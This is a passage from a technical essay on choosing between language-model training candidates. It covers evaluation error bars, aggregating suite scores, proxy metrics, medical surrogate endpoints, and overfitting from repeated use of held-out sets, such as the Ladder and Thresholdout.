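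Miller advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero to remove prediction noise. At that setting, a model always gives its most likely answer. On a true-or-false test, a question it got right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it got right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. The answers no longer vary, but scores now differ more between questions, and repeating the questions can't reduce that variation.

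All these formulas assume that questions are independent. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, so a model that misunderstands a passage may get several wrong. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, as if the test had only a ninth as many questions.

*evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating error bars, notes that researchers have largely reported test scores without them. The error bars they do report may be too narrow. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models were 40% to 60% too small.

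A team that compares two equally good models on 43 tasks should expect about two differences to look significant by chance. This is one reason to decide on group scores in advance instead of searching the individual results for a winner.

### What an average hides

OlmoBaseEval's group scores are plain averages, so models with very different strengths can score about the same. For example, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano and Google's Gemma 2, each with 9 billion parameters, score 49.8 and 48.8 in mathematics. Nemotron leads by 82.3 to 68.5 on school problems, but Gemma leads by 32.9 to 4.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

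A single odd result can also decide a comparison. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model scores 79.8 on the nine written-answer tests, against 73.5 for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Without CoQA, where Gemma scored 12.4, Gemma would lead 81.2 to 80.5. Gemma does almost as well as Olmo on the multiple-choice version of CoQA, so its low score probably reflects how it phrases answers more than how well it reads.

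A score of zero is particularly suspect. Granite 3.3 gets 0.0 on HumanEval, which uses Python, but 22.3 on versions of the same problems in other programming languages. Most likely, the test program couldn't process its Python answers. Reading a few of those answers would show whether this is what happened, and is worth doing before using the code average to compare Granite with another model.

Equal weights don't give tests equal influence. Among the 12 models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters that Ettinger and colleagues compared, scores span 10 points on HellaSwag and 35 on CoQA, so CoQA has far more effect on the ranking. Small tests also contribute more noise. When a test of 5,000 questions is averaged with one of 164, and accuracy is 60% on both, the smaller test accounts for 97% of the average's sampling variance. Grouping does prevent one kind of imbalance. Base Easy has 21 tests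 of knowledge and language, three of code and one of mathematics, so without grouping, mathematics would get 4% of the weight.

The weights in an evaluation suite reflect how much of one skill a team would give up for another. The Olmo team trained 1-billion-parameter models on data mixes designed for different goals and measured their bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Data mix | Question answering | Mathematics | Code |
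|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.017 | 0.719 | 0.592 |
| For question answering | 0.972 | 0.643 | 0.535 |
| For mathematics | 0.979 | 0.586 | 0.497 |
| For code | 0.986 | 0.619 | 0.481 |
| Final mix | 0.995 | 0.617 | 0.489 |

The mathematics mix is best when the three scores have equal weight. If question answering and mathematics count equally, the code mix becomes better only when code has more than 56% of the total weight. Ettinger and colleagues attribute the final mix's slightly worse results to balancing several goals, but the final mix is not the best choice under any weighting of these three scores. Noise between training runs and the team's limits on how often it could repeat scarce text may each explain part of the difference.

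### Minimum requirements

In a weighted average, a large enough gain on one test can make up for any loss on another. The safety score in *Tulu 3* fell by 7.6 points over the last two stages of training. In an average of twelve equally weighted scores, a gain of 0.7 points on each of the other eleven would more than make up for that. A minimum requirement prevents this. If the team had required a safety score of at least 90, it would have rejected both later versions, however much they had improved elsewhere.

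A minimum score suits qualities that a product can't do without. Under a minimum of 90, raising a score from 91 to 99 makes no difference, so a weight suits qualities where more is always better. Teams can combine the two by discarding every candidate that falls below a minimum and choosing the one with the highest weighted average from the rest.

Minimum scores should also allow for sampling error. A model whose true score is exactly 90% will score below 90% on about half of all tests. To be 95% confident that the true score is above 90%, a team with 500 questions should require a measured score of about 92%. Adding requirements also makes a sound model more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent requirements, that likelihood is about 40%.

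### Commercial suites and Wei's criteria

Commercial laboratories disclose much less about how they choose between models. In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert says they work to improve results on about 50 priority tests and publish results for some of the public ones at the end. He also says that none of them reveals which public benchmarks it held out. Lambert worked on Olmo 3 at a non-profit institute and cites no source for the figure of 50, so it is best read as an informed estimate.

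Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, which Miller calls a notable exception. Wang points out that the intervals were often about 7 points either way, too wide to support many of the report's comparisons, because Meta didn't pair the models' answers. Miller works at Anthropic and Wang at Meta, so researchers at both companies know of better methods, but their papers don't show what either company does when it picks a model.

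Commercial suites also have to test agents, models that use software tools over many steps, which OlmoBaseEval doesn't do. An agent's score depends heavily on the software around the model. Lambert reports that on one environment from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without such software and 97.1% with a hand-written version. On Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, giving GPT-5.2 three to five times as long raised its score by 6 to 15 points. A team comparing agents therefore has to fix the software and time limits in advance, as well as the questions.

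Wei, who created the multilingual mathematics test MGSM while at Google, argues in *Successful language model evals* that a good test has at least 1,000 examples, few errors, very accurate grading and a single headline number. It should also be easy to run, measure something central to intelligence, and leave room for better models to score higher. He stopped using Natural Questions, a popular test, when GPT-4's apparent mistakes became more likely to be errors in the answer key.

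OlmoBaseEval meets some of these criteria better than others. The team limited most tests to 30 minutes on one GPU and meant its analysis of scale to leave room for improvement. But it kept Natural Questions, alongside a multiple-choice version, and held out BIG-Bench Hard, some of whose tasks Wei considers too trivial to support conclusions about intelligence. The threshold of 1,000 examples isn't decisive. Wei counts HumanEval among the successes despite its 164 problems, and even with 1,000 questions, a typical paired comparison can detect only gaps of about 3 points or more.

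OlmoBaseEval differs most from Wei's advice in reporting separate scores for its six groups instead of a single number, which Wei considers critical. A single number makes a public benchmark easy to understand and remember. It also means that a team choosing a model has to agree on its priorities before the results come in. With separate scores, two candidates can each win three of the six groups.

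## How the suite settles disagreements between proxies

A team can prevent that deadlock by agreeing, before it trains anything, how it will choose between candidates. It names one primary measure, such as a weighted average of the six groups, and sets minimum scores that every candidate must reach. It also fixes the questions, the number of attempts at each, how large a lead must be to count, and what to do if no candidate has one. If any of this is left open until the results are in, somebody can argue for whichever rule favours the candidate they already liked.

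The team then trains the candidates and runs the suite on all of them under the same conditions. It discards any candidate that misses a minimum, compares the others in pairs, and divides each difference by its standard error. If one candidate has a clear lead, the team picks it, even if another has a better loss or reward. Next, it runs the held-out set once, on the winner and the current model. If the held-out results don't show the improvement, the team can keep the current model or write new tests, but it shouldn't try the runner-up on the same held-out set.

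The last step is to write down which candidate each proxy would have picked. This takes minutes, but it is easy to skip because the team already knows which candidate did best on the suite. Without this record, the team won't know which proxies to follow when it can't run the suite.

### An example with four candidates

Suppose a team has tried four recipes for the same model.

| Candidate | Validation loss | Reward | KL from starting model | Suite score |
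|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.92 | 0.8 | 5 | 61.0 |
| B | 1.95 | 1.6 | 22 | 60.1 |
| C | 1.97 | 1.2 | 11 | 63.4 |
| D | 1.94 | 0.6 | 3 | 60.5 |

A has the lowest loss, B has the highest reward, and D has moved least from the starting model. C has the highest suite score, despite the worst loss of the four.

If the paired standard error of each difference is 0.9 points, C's lead of 2.4 points over A is 2.7 standard errors. The usual threshold of 1.96 is meant for a single comparison. Four candidates make six pairs, and dividing the 5% error rate among all six raises the threshold to 2.64, which C still just exceeds. The team picks C. (Like most winning scores, 63.4 is probably a little too high.)

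With a standard error of 2.5 points, the same lead is less than one standard error. The 95% interval for the true difference runs from A being 2.5 points better to C being 7.3 points better. C is still the best guess, and choosing it is reasonable if the candidates cost the same to run and a mistake is easy to reverse. If a mistake would have serious consequences, the team needs more evidence, but cutting the standard error from 2.5 to 0.9 points takes nearly eight times as many questions. The team could also use a tie-break agreed beforehand, such as running cost. It shouldn't switch to loss just because loss gives a clear winner.

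A minimum requirement can change the result in either case. Suppose the team required a safety score of 90 and C scored 84 with little sampling error. C would be excluded, and A's half-point lead over D would be a tie even with the smaller standard error.

How well each proxy agrees with the suite also depends on the standard error. Loss, reward and low KL each put three of the six pairs in the same order as the suite, which is no better than guessing. But A, B and D score within 0.9 points of one another on the suite, so its order for those three pairs is mostly luck. If the standard error is 0.9, the suite clearly separates C from each of the other candidates. On those three pairs, reward agrees with the suite twice, low KL once and loss never. Reward therefore has the best record, even though the candidate with the highest reward has the lowest suite score.

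### How a proxy earns trust

Three clear pairs are far too few to judge a proxy. To be trusted, a proxy must rank candidates correctly over many decisions where the right answer is known. Finding those answers is expensive because it requires training the rejected candidates too. Teams choosing pretraining data had usually trained one large model on the data that won in small experiments, so they never saw how a large model trained on the losing data would have turned out.

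In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on all 25 of their text corpora, including the corpora that lost the comparisons. They used 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. They stopped the extra seeds early at the smaller sizes. For each pair of corpora, the correct choice was the one whose 1-billion-parameter models had the higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests.

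Ranking the corpora by the test scores of models with 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%. Each of these models needed roughly 2% of the compute of a large one. The 25 corpora make 300 pairs, so this method would have ranked about 60 of them wrongly. Some of those errors probably come from noise in the large models' scores, since a large model's accuracy could vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 points.

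Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating the trend from several small model sizes, and none gave better decisions than ranking at a single size with the same compute. This is a little surprising, because a ranking at one size can't show that one corpus will overtake another as models grow.

Decision accuracy varied widely between tests. About a hundred-thousandth of the target compute was enough to predict the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, which the Olmo team dropped for being too noisy, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained copies of the large models themselves.

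For many tests, the probability that a small model gave to the correct answer was a better proxy than its accuracy. With this metric and 0.01% of the target compute, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC and two coding tests. The target was the large model's accuracy, so this is stronger evidence for such metrics than the signal-to-noise study by Heineman's team, which used one metric at both sizes. But as the small models approached the size of the target, accuracy tended to become the better predictor.

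On two mathematics tests, neither proxy did much better than chance. Decision accuracy rose above 80% only when the researchers also replaced the large model's accuracy with the probability it assigned to the correct answer. This improves the proxy's record by changing the ground truth, and the researchers leave open whether the change is justified.

### Proxies from worked solutions

A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow a solution. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, used this to build proxies for hard reasoning tests. A candidate model reads a worked solution in one pass. At each token, the researchers record ten statistics, such as how uncertain the model was and whether the solution's next token was among its five most likely. They average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens in eight ways,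 which gives 80 proxies. Some of these averages give more weight to rare tokens or to points where the model was uncertain.

They tested these on 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, and six benchmarks covering competition mathematics, programming, science and professional knowledge. The "expert" solutions came from three large open models, and the researchers kept those with wrong answers to allow for imperfect experts. In each round they held out two benchmarks and chose or fitted a proxy using the scores of 60% of the models on the other four. They then used the proxy to rank all 18 models on the held-out pair.

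| Predictor | Mean rank correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Loss on the worked solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities | 0.33 |
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| One proxy | 0.54 |
| Three proxies combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 proxies combined | 0.81 |

If the scores were normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.36 would mean that about 62% of pairs were in the right order, and 0.81 would mean about 81%.

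In the comparison between 0.81 and 0.36, the combined proxy has the advantage of both worked solutions to the test questions and known scores from other tests. The first row has the solutions but not the scores, and it is no better than loss on web text, so most of the gain seems to come from fitting the proxies to known scores. No single proxy did well everywhere, and even the best one in hindsight averaged only 0.62. The 0.81 is also not purely a test on new models, because the 18 ranked models included those the researchers had used for fitting.

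Patel and colleagues then ranked the 25 corpora from *DataDecide*. Their best proxy reached a decision accuracy above 85% using models with only 4 million parameters and about 0.001% of the target compute. Matching that accuracy with small models' test scores took more than 10% of the target compute, so the paper claims a roughly 10,000-fold reduction. The reduction is much smaller when compared with Magnusson's probability metric, which passed 80% on several individual tests with 0.01% of the target compute. Patel and colleagues also chose the best of their 80 proxies after seeing the results, so it would probably do somewhat worse on 25 new corpora.

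In a third experiment, they used the first 80,000 training steps of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to forecast its accuracy after 1.4 million steps. Over ten tests, the proxy's forecasts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But loss or compute gave a better forecast than the proxy on five of the ten tests. On ARC Easy, the forecast from loss was off by 0.1 points and the proxy's by 4.9.

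The method for ranking different models requires worked solutions and existing benchmark scores, so a team that had never run its suite would have nothing to fit the proxies to. Patel and colleagues haven't tested the approach on agents, long documents or open-ended writing, where good solutions are harder to define.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have worked on the same problem for decades. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that replaces an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion: a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. This requires the surrogate to predict the outcome and to capture the treatment's whole effect on it. In simplified form, for an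 outcome Y, a surrogate S and a treatment Z, the second requirement is

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

Once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received should tell us nothing more about the outcome. (Prentice's own version, which *Informed decision‐making* sets out, uses the risk of an event over time.)

In the weight decay experiments by Han's team, knowing the training recipe helped predict a model's fine-tuned performance even when its loss was already known.

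Prentice's requirements are demanding, and Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) point out that they are hard to verify and are equivalent to his definition only for yes-or-no outcomes. But ignoring them can do serious harm. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many irregular extra heartbeats had a much higher risk of sudden death, and that certain drugs suppressed the extra beats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year in the United States eventually took these drugs, although no trial had checked whether the drugs prolonged life. Many doctors thought such a trial would be unethical because the benefit seemed so obvious, according to NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018).

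The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) went ahead anyway, with patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they improved the surrogate.

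Fleming and DeMets describe several ways this can happen. The surrogate may be a sign of the disease without causing the harm, or the disease may cause harm in ways that the surrogate doesn't reflect. The treatment may also have harmful effects of its own, which they consider the most important of these. A reward model has a similar weakness if training changes something it doesn't measure.

Their cholesterol example suggests that a surrogate can be reliable for one treatment but not another. Across 50 trials of diets and drugs that lowered cholesterol by an average of 10%, deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24%, and total deaths rose by 1%. A later trial of simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. A team that tracks its proxies should likewise keep separate records for different kinds of change, such as model size and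 training time.

### Why correlation isn't enough

Fleming and DeMets wrote that "a correlate does not a surrogate make." A correlation across existing models shows that models with better proxy scores tend to be better, but a team needs to know whether a particular change that raises the proxy will also improve the model.

The average proxy score can rise while the average outcome gets worse, even if the two rise together on every prompt. Suppose that an extra point of reward adds one unit of usefulness on nine prompts out of ten, and 20 units on the tenth, where the user has a serious problem. A new recipe raises the reward by one point on each of the nine ordinary prompts and lowers it by one point on the tenth. The average reward rises by 0.8, while average usefulness falls by 1.1.

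In what statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) notes that neither a strong correlation nor knowing that the surrogate has a positive causal effect on the outcome is enough to rule this out. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together are enough: higher surrogate values go with better outcomes, the treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards, and treated patients do better than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. Checking the last condition requires measuring the outcome.

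Even the correlation may be smaller than it looks. Technology companies run A/B tests, in which a random share of users gets a new version of a product. They often have to judge the new version by short-term proxies for an outcome such as whether people keep using the service. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues, 2023) points out that chance can affect the proxy and the outcome together. In the paper's simulated example, the true effects on the two have a correlation of 0.2, but the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance, so the measured effects have a correlation of 0.53. Something similar can happen with language models if a lucky random seed improves both the loss and the suite score.

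To choose between proxies, Tripuraneni and colleagues use the correlation between a change's measured effect on the proxy and its true effect on the outcome:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / effect variance)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The noise variance is the measurement error in one experiment, and the effect variance is how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments.

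The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy X has an r of 0.9 and noise variance eight times its effect variance, while proxy Y has an r of 0.5 and noise variance a quarter of its effect variance. Y is better, because its quality is 0.45 and X's is 0.30. With 100 times as many users, the noise variance of both proxies shrinks a hundredfold, and X becomes better, with a quality of 0.87 compared with 0.50 for Y.

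Tripuraneni and colleagues estimated these quantities from 307 past A/B tests of a recommendation system. Their best combination of three proxies had a quality of 0.30 on tests they hadn't used to fit it, and the best single proxy had 0.26. If effects follow a normal curve centred on zero, a quality of 0.30 means the proxy and the true outcome move in the same direction about 60% of the time. That is modest for such a carefully built proxy, although it includes many experiments whose effects are too small for the direction to matter much.

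### When to follow a proxy

Many teams will object that a full suite is too slow or too noisy for everyday decisions. The objection is partly right. If one candidate is truly one point better than another and the standard error is 2.5 points, the suite ranks the pair correctly only about 66% of the time. A proxy that ranks such close pairs correctly 80% of the time would be the better guide. If the standard error is 0.9 points, the suite is right 87% of the time and the proxy is worse. (An overall decision accuracy of 80%, like the one in *DataDecide*, doesn't settle this, because it includes easy pairs.)

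A team can combine a proxy with the true metric instead of relying on only one. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, studied how to do this at Netflix. The company can measure whether subscribers stay, but most changes affect this too little to detect. He derives a weighted average of the two metrics for deciding whether to launch a change. The true metric gets more weight as the experiment grows, and the proxy gets more weight when it is a better proxy.

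A simpler version of the same idea works for the four candidates. Suppose that loss has predicted past differences in suite score with a standard error of 1.5 points, and now predicts that A will beat C by one point. If the errors are independent, the team can combine this prediction with the suite's result, weighting each by one over its squared standard error. With a suite error of 0.9 points, the suite's result gets more weight, and the combined estimate puts C ahead by 1.5 points. With a suite error of 2.5 points, the prediction from loss gets more weight, and the combined estimate puts A ahead by 0.1 points, in effect a tie.

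This calculation assumes that loss will keep predicting as well as it has. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) lists what must stay stable when a company trains a proxy on earlier users and applies it to new ones, including the relationship between the proxy and the outcome and the way the treatment affects the proxy. Overoptimising a reward score can change both, so a reward model's good record is a poor reason to prefer candidate B.

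Teams can save time by using proxies the way Fleming and DeMets recommend using surrogates in drug trials. Surrogates are useful in early trials, to find out whether a treatment is promising, but the final trial should almost always measure the clinical outcome. Similarly, a model team can use a proxy to cut forty ideas to five and then run the suite on the five. Wrongly dropping one idea out of forty usually does little harm. A proxy is also good enough for small changes that are easy to undo, if it has been reliable for similar changes before. Teams should use the suite to decide which model to release and to make any other decision that would be hard to reverse.

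Evidence from Netflix suggests that even a good proxy can support launches that longer-term results do not. *PROXIMA* (2026) summarises a study of 200 A/B tests at the company, in which predictions from 14 days of data were consistent with results after 63 days in 95% of cases. Precision for launch decisions was 79%, so roughly one in five of the launches that the proxy supported lacked support from the longer results. The consistency figure is probably higher because many changes have no clear effect, and a proxy can easily match the outcome in those cases.

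A team that screens candidates with a proxy should sometimes run the suite on the ones it rejected. Otherwise, it will find the bad models that passed the screen but miss the good ones that didn't. It should also wait for enough decisions before judging the proxy's accuracy. If a proxy is right in 16 out of 20 independent decisions, its measured accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%.

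## What repeated use does to a held-out set

If a team consults its primary evaluation suite for every decision, the suite becomes a development set. How much its scores then mislead depends on how many candidates the team compares and whether it uses earlier scores to design later ones.

### The cost of picking a winner

If a team tests 20 equally good variants of a recipe and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner's score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

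Picking the highest scorer is still sensible, because in practice variants differ in quality and part of the winner's lead is usually real. Testing the winner on fresh questions shows how much of that lead is real, which is why the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

The inflation is smaller when the variants resemble one another, because luck that raises every score equally doesn't help any variant win. If the errors of the 20 equal variants have a correlation of 0.5, the winner's excess falls from 1.9 points to 1.3, and with a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 0.6.

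When a team fixes all its candidates before seeing any scores, a large test can handle a huge number of them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result for k models and n independent test questions:

probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

With 10,000 questions and 1,000 models, the team can be 95% confident that every score is within 2.3 points of its true value. With a million models, the margin grows only to 3.0 points.

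### When each choice depends on earlier scores

That formula stops applying once the team uses one model's score to design the next, because the later models are no longer independent of the questions. Blum and Hardt show how bad this can get with an attack on a competition leaderboard that scores yes-or-no predictions. An attacker who knows nothing about the task submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer.

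Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 answers and the attacker makes 400 submissions. The best single submission will score about 52.3%. The majority vote will score about 57%, because each submission it includes agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. On new questions, the vote will still score 50%. The inflation grows with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of answers, so a hundred times as many submissions inflate the score roughly ten times as much, until it nears 100%.

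A team does something similar when it tests hundreds of small changes to a recipe and keeps all the ones that seem to help. Its changes won't combine as neatly as votes, so the damage should be smaller. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) lists the internal benchmarks that companies use before deploying a system as an example of tests that can become unreliable in this way.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an ordinary analysis of random data. Each example had 10,000 variables and a yes-or-no label unrelated to any of them, and there were 10,000 examples in the training set and 10,000 in the held-out set. The simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets and 50% on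 fresh data. Agreement between the training and held-out scores, normally a good sign, was no evidence here that the classifier would work on new data, because the analyst had used both sets to choose the variables.

### The Ladder

Both defences limit how much anyone can learn from the held-out set. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the best published score by more than a step size the organiser chooses, say 1 point. The leaderboard then shows the new score, rounded to the nearest point. Otherwise it shows the old one again.

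Suppose the best published score is 62. If one submission scores 62.7 and another scores 55, the submitter sees 62 for both and can't tell which was better. If a submission scores 63.4, the submitter sees 63, and the next submission must score above 64 to change the published score.

The proof counts the different histories a submitter could see. With a step of 1 point, the best published score can improve at most about 100 times between 0 and 100, however many submissions there are. The timing of those improvements and the new scores are enough to describe the whole exchange. That allows far fewer histories than an ordinary leaderboard, so the formula for models fixed in advance can cover every model the submitter might design. The error in the best published score is then at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which hardly grows with the number of submissions.

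This guarantee applies only to the best score so far, not to the runner-up's, and it doesn't show which skills improved. A participant can also get around it by cheating with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, up to logarithmic factors.

The proven guarantee is also too loose for most language model teams. By the paper's formula, keeping the error within 5 points over 1,000 submissions, with 95% confidence, requires about 350,000 questions. The method does much better in practice. Blum and Hardt tested a version that has no fixed step and publishes a score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the paired difference. When they attacked it with random submissions on a leaderboard of 4,000 answers, the error was no larger than one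 would expect from the luckiest random guess.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real contest on Kaggle, a machine learning competition site. The Ladder's rankings nearly matched Kaggle's, apart from a few swaps in the top ten that were not statistically significant. So the method did little harm to honest competitors, although this contest had shown little overfitting to begin with.

A model team can apply the same idea without any software by keeping to the winning margin it agreed in advance and not looking at the scores of models that miss it. Not looking is harder, because engineers want to know why their idea failed. A score rounded to the nearest point carries at most about 7 bits of information, while a list of right and wrong answers to 500 questions can carry up to 500 bits. Reading the failed questions can reveal even more.

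### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues allow more kinds of question than the Ladder does. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can reach the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout, which works like this:

1. The analyst submits a quantity to check, such as a model's accuracy, and the program calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two results differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the training result. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
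3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out result with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. Here it limits how much any single example can influence the answers. An analyst who can't learn much about individual examples can't fit a model to them, even when each query depends on earlier answers.

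Thresholdout guarantees that, with high probability, every answer will be within a chosen distance of the truth until the budget runs out. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of overfitted results grows more slowly than the square of that size. Confirming a correct result uses almost none of the budget.

In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When Dwork and colleagues added 20 variables that really did relate to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the threshold was 4 percentage points, so an answer could be off by that much, which is more than the difference between most candidates a team has to compare. Even these settings were too lenient for the proof to apply. For answers within 5 points over 1,000 queries, with 95% confidence, the paper's main theorem asks for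 about 7 million held-out examples for each overfitted result in the budget. (The paper says that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.)

Language model teams also rarely have a training set that resembles their tests, but the theorem holds without one because any other estimate can take the place of the training result. A team could use its development score as the estimate and have Thresholdout report only when the held-out score disagrees. This would work much better with a large stock of similar questions than with a test of 164 problems.

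### How much harm reuse has done

After these warnings, researchers expected to find serious overfitting in the most heavily used tests. One of these was CIFAR-10, an image recognition test that researchers had used to select models for years. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new images for the test, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% on the new images for a wide range of models, which at first looks like overfitting.

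The pattern of the drops suggests a cause other than reuse, because the newer and more accurate models lost less. If reuse were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had the most earlier scores to learn from. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) found the same pattern on a second test. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old images went with a gain of more than a point on the new ones. The paper's explanation for the drops is that the new images were slightly harder.

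A new test set can always differ from the old one in some way, which makes these results hard to interpret. Kaggle's contests avoid most of this problem because Kaggle usually splits one test set at random into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than 1 percentage point of accuracy.

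Simple arithmetic can account for a result that small. With 10,000 examples and accuracy around 80%, the standard error is 0.4 points. The best of 10,000 equally good submissions would score about 1.5 points above its true accuracy if the submissions' errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.9 between errors, the gap would be 0.5 points. Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. If people use the held-out set only to check whether their latest attempt is well above their previous best, they are following the Ladder's rule without knowing it.

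Automated tuning gives more cause for concern, perhaps because a program tries more settings than a person would. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined past studies of automatic searches for good training settings and found some harm from overfitting to the validation scores in about 40% of runs.

The Kaggle results don't transfer easily to language models, because their tests are often much smaller. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes machine learning test sets as typically having at least ten thousand examples. HumanEval has 164 problems. With the same accuracy, number of submissions and correlation as in the arithmetic above, its best score would be inflated by 3.8 points instead of 0.5. Very small test sets also caused some of the exceptions that Roelofs and colleagues found, including a contest with 400 public and 100 private examples. In other exceptions,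 the public and private parts came from different sources, such as different people in a contest about brain recordings.

Competitors on Kaggle also can't hide their failed attempts from the organiser, whereas AI developers can sometimes keep theirs private. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper about the public ranking Chatbot Arena, found that some companies tested many private versions of a model there and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each rating had a standard error of 8 points, the highest-rated one would look about 16 points better than it was. This inflation would disappear if the company released that version and the ranking counted only new votes for it, but some would remain if the old votes still counted.

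Automated AI researchers could make selection inflation much larger. A human team might compare 20 recipes in a month, but an automated researcher could compare 1,000, and the top score among 1,000 equally good recipes is on average 3.2 standard errors too high. An automated researcher can also adapt to every score, as the leaderboard attack does. The right precaution is to score such systems on unseen tests, as Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues did in work from August 2026.

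### An unseen suite in practice

The Kaggle studies checked whether a score holds up on new questions of the same kind. A team choosing a training recipe also needs to know whether its choices improved a skill in general or only the score on one test of it. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) could check this in *Tülu 3* because they had a different, unseen test for most skills. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning and at the end of training.

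| Skill | Development test: after fine-tuning | Development test: final | Unseen test: after fine-tuning | Unseen test: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU; GPQA) | 65.9 | 68.2 | 31.9 | 35.7 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard; AGIEval) | 67.9 | 66.0 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics (MATH; DeepMind Math) | 31.5 | 43.7 | 32.3 | 35.4 |
| Code (HumanEval; BigCodeBench) | 86.2 | 83.9 | 11.5 | 7.4 |
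| Following instructions (IFEval; IFEval-OOD) | 72.8 | 82.4 | 17.6 | 24.3 |
| Average | 64.9 | 68.8 | 29.9 | 32.4 |

The average rose by 3.9 points on the development tests and 2.5 on the unseen ones, so the later stages produced a better model overall. In mathematics, however, the score rose by 12.2 points on the development test but only 3.1 on the unseen one. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 9.3 points on MATH and 0.1 on DeepMind Math.

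Lambert and colleagues accept that they overfitted to MATH to some extent, and think formatting is the main cause. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the trained models also used it for DeepMind Math, where it wasn't needed. This often disrupted their reasoning and caused errors when a program read their answers. The models may therefore have gained some skill that their scores on this unseen test didn't reflect.

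On the harder unseen code test, the larger model's score rose from 12.2% to 21.6% over the later stages, but the smaller model's fell from 11.5% to 7.4%. The paper's claim that these stages still improved code on that test therefore holds only for the larger model. The smaller model's drop is weak evidence of harm, because the team used only 148 BigCodeBench problems and a fall from 17 solved problems to 11 could easily be chance.

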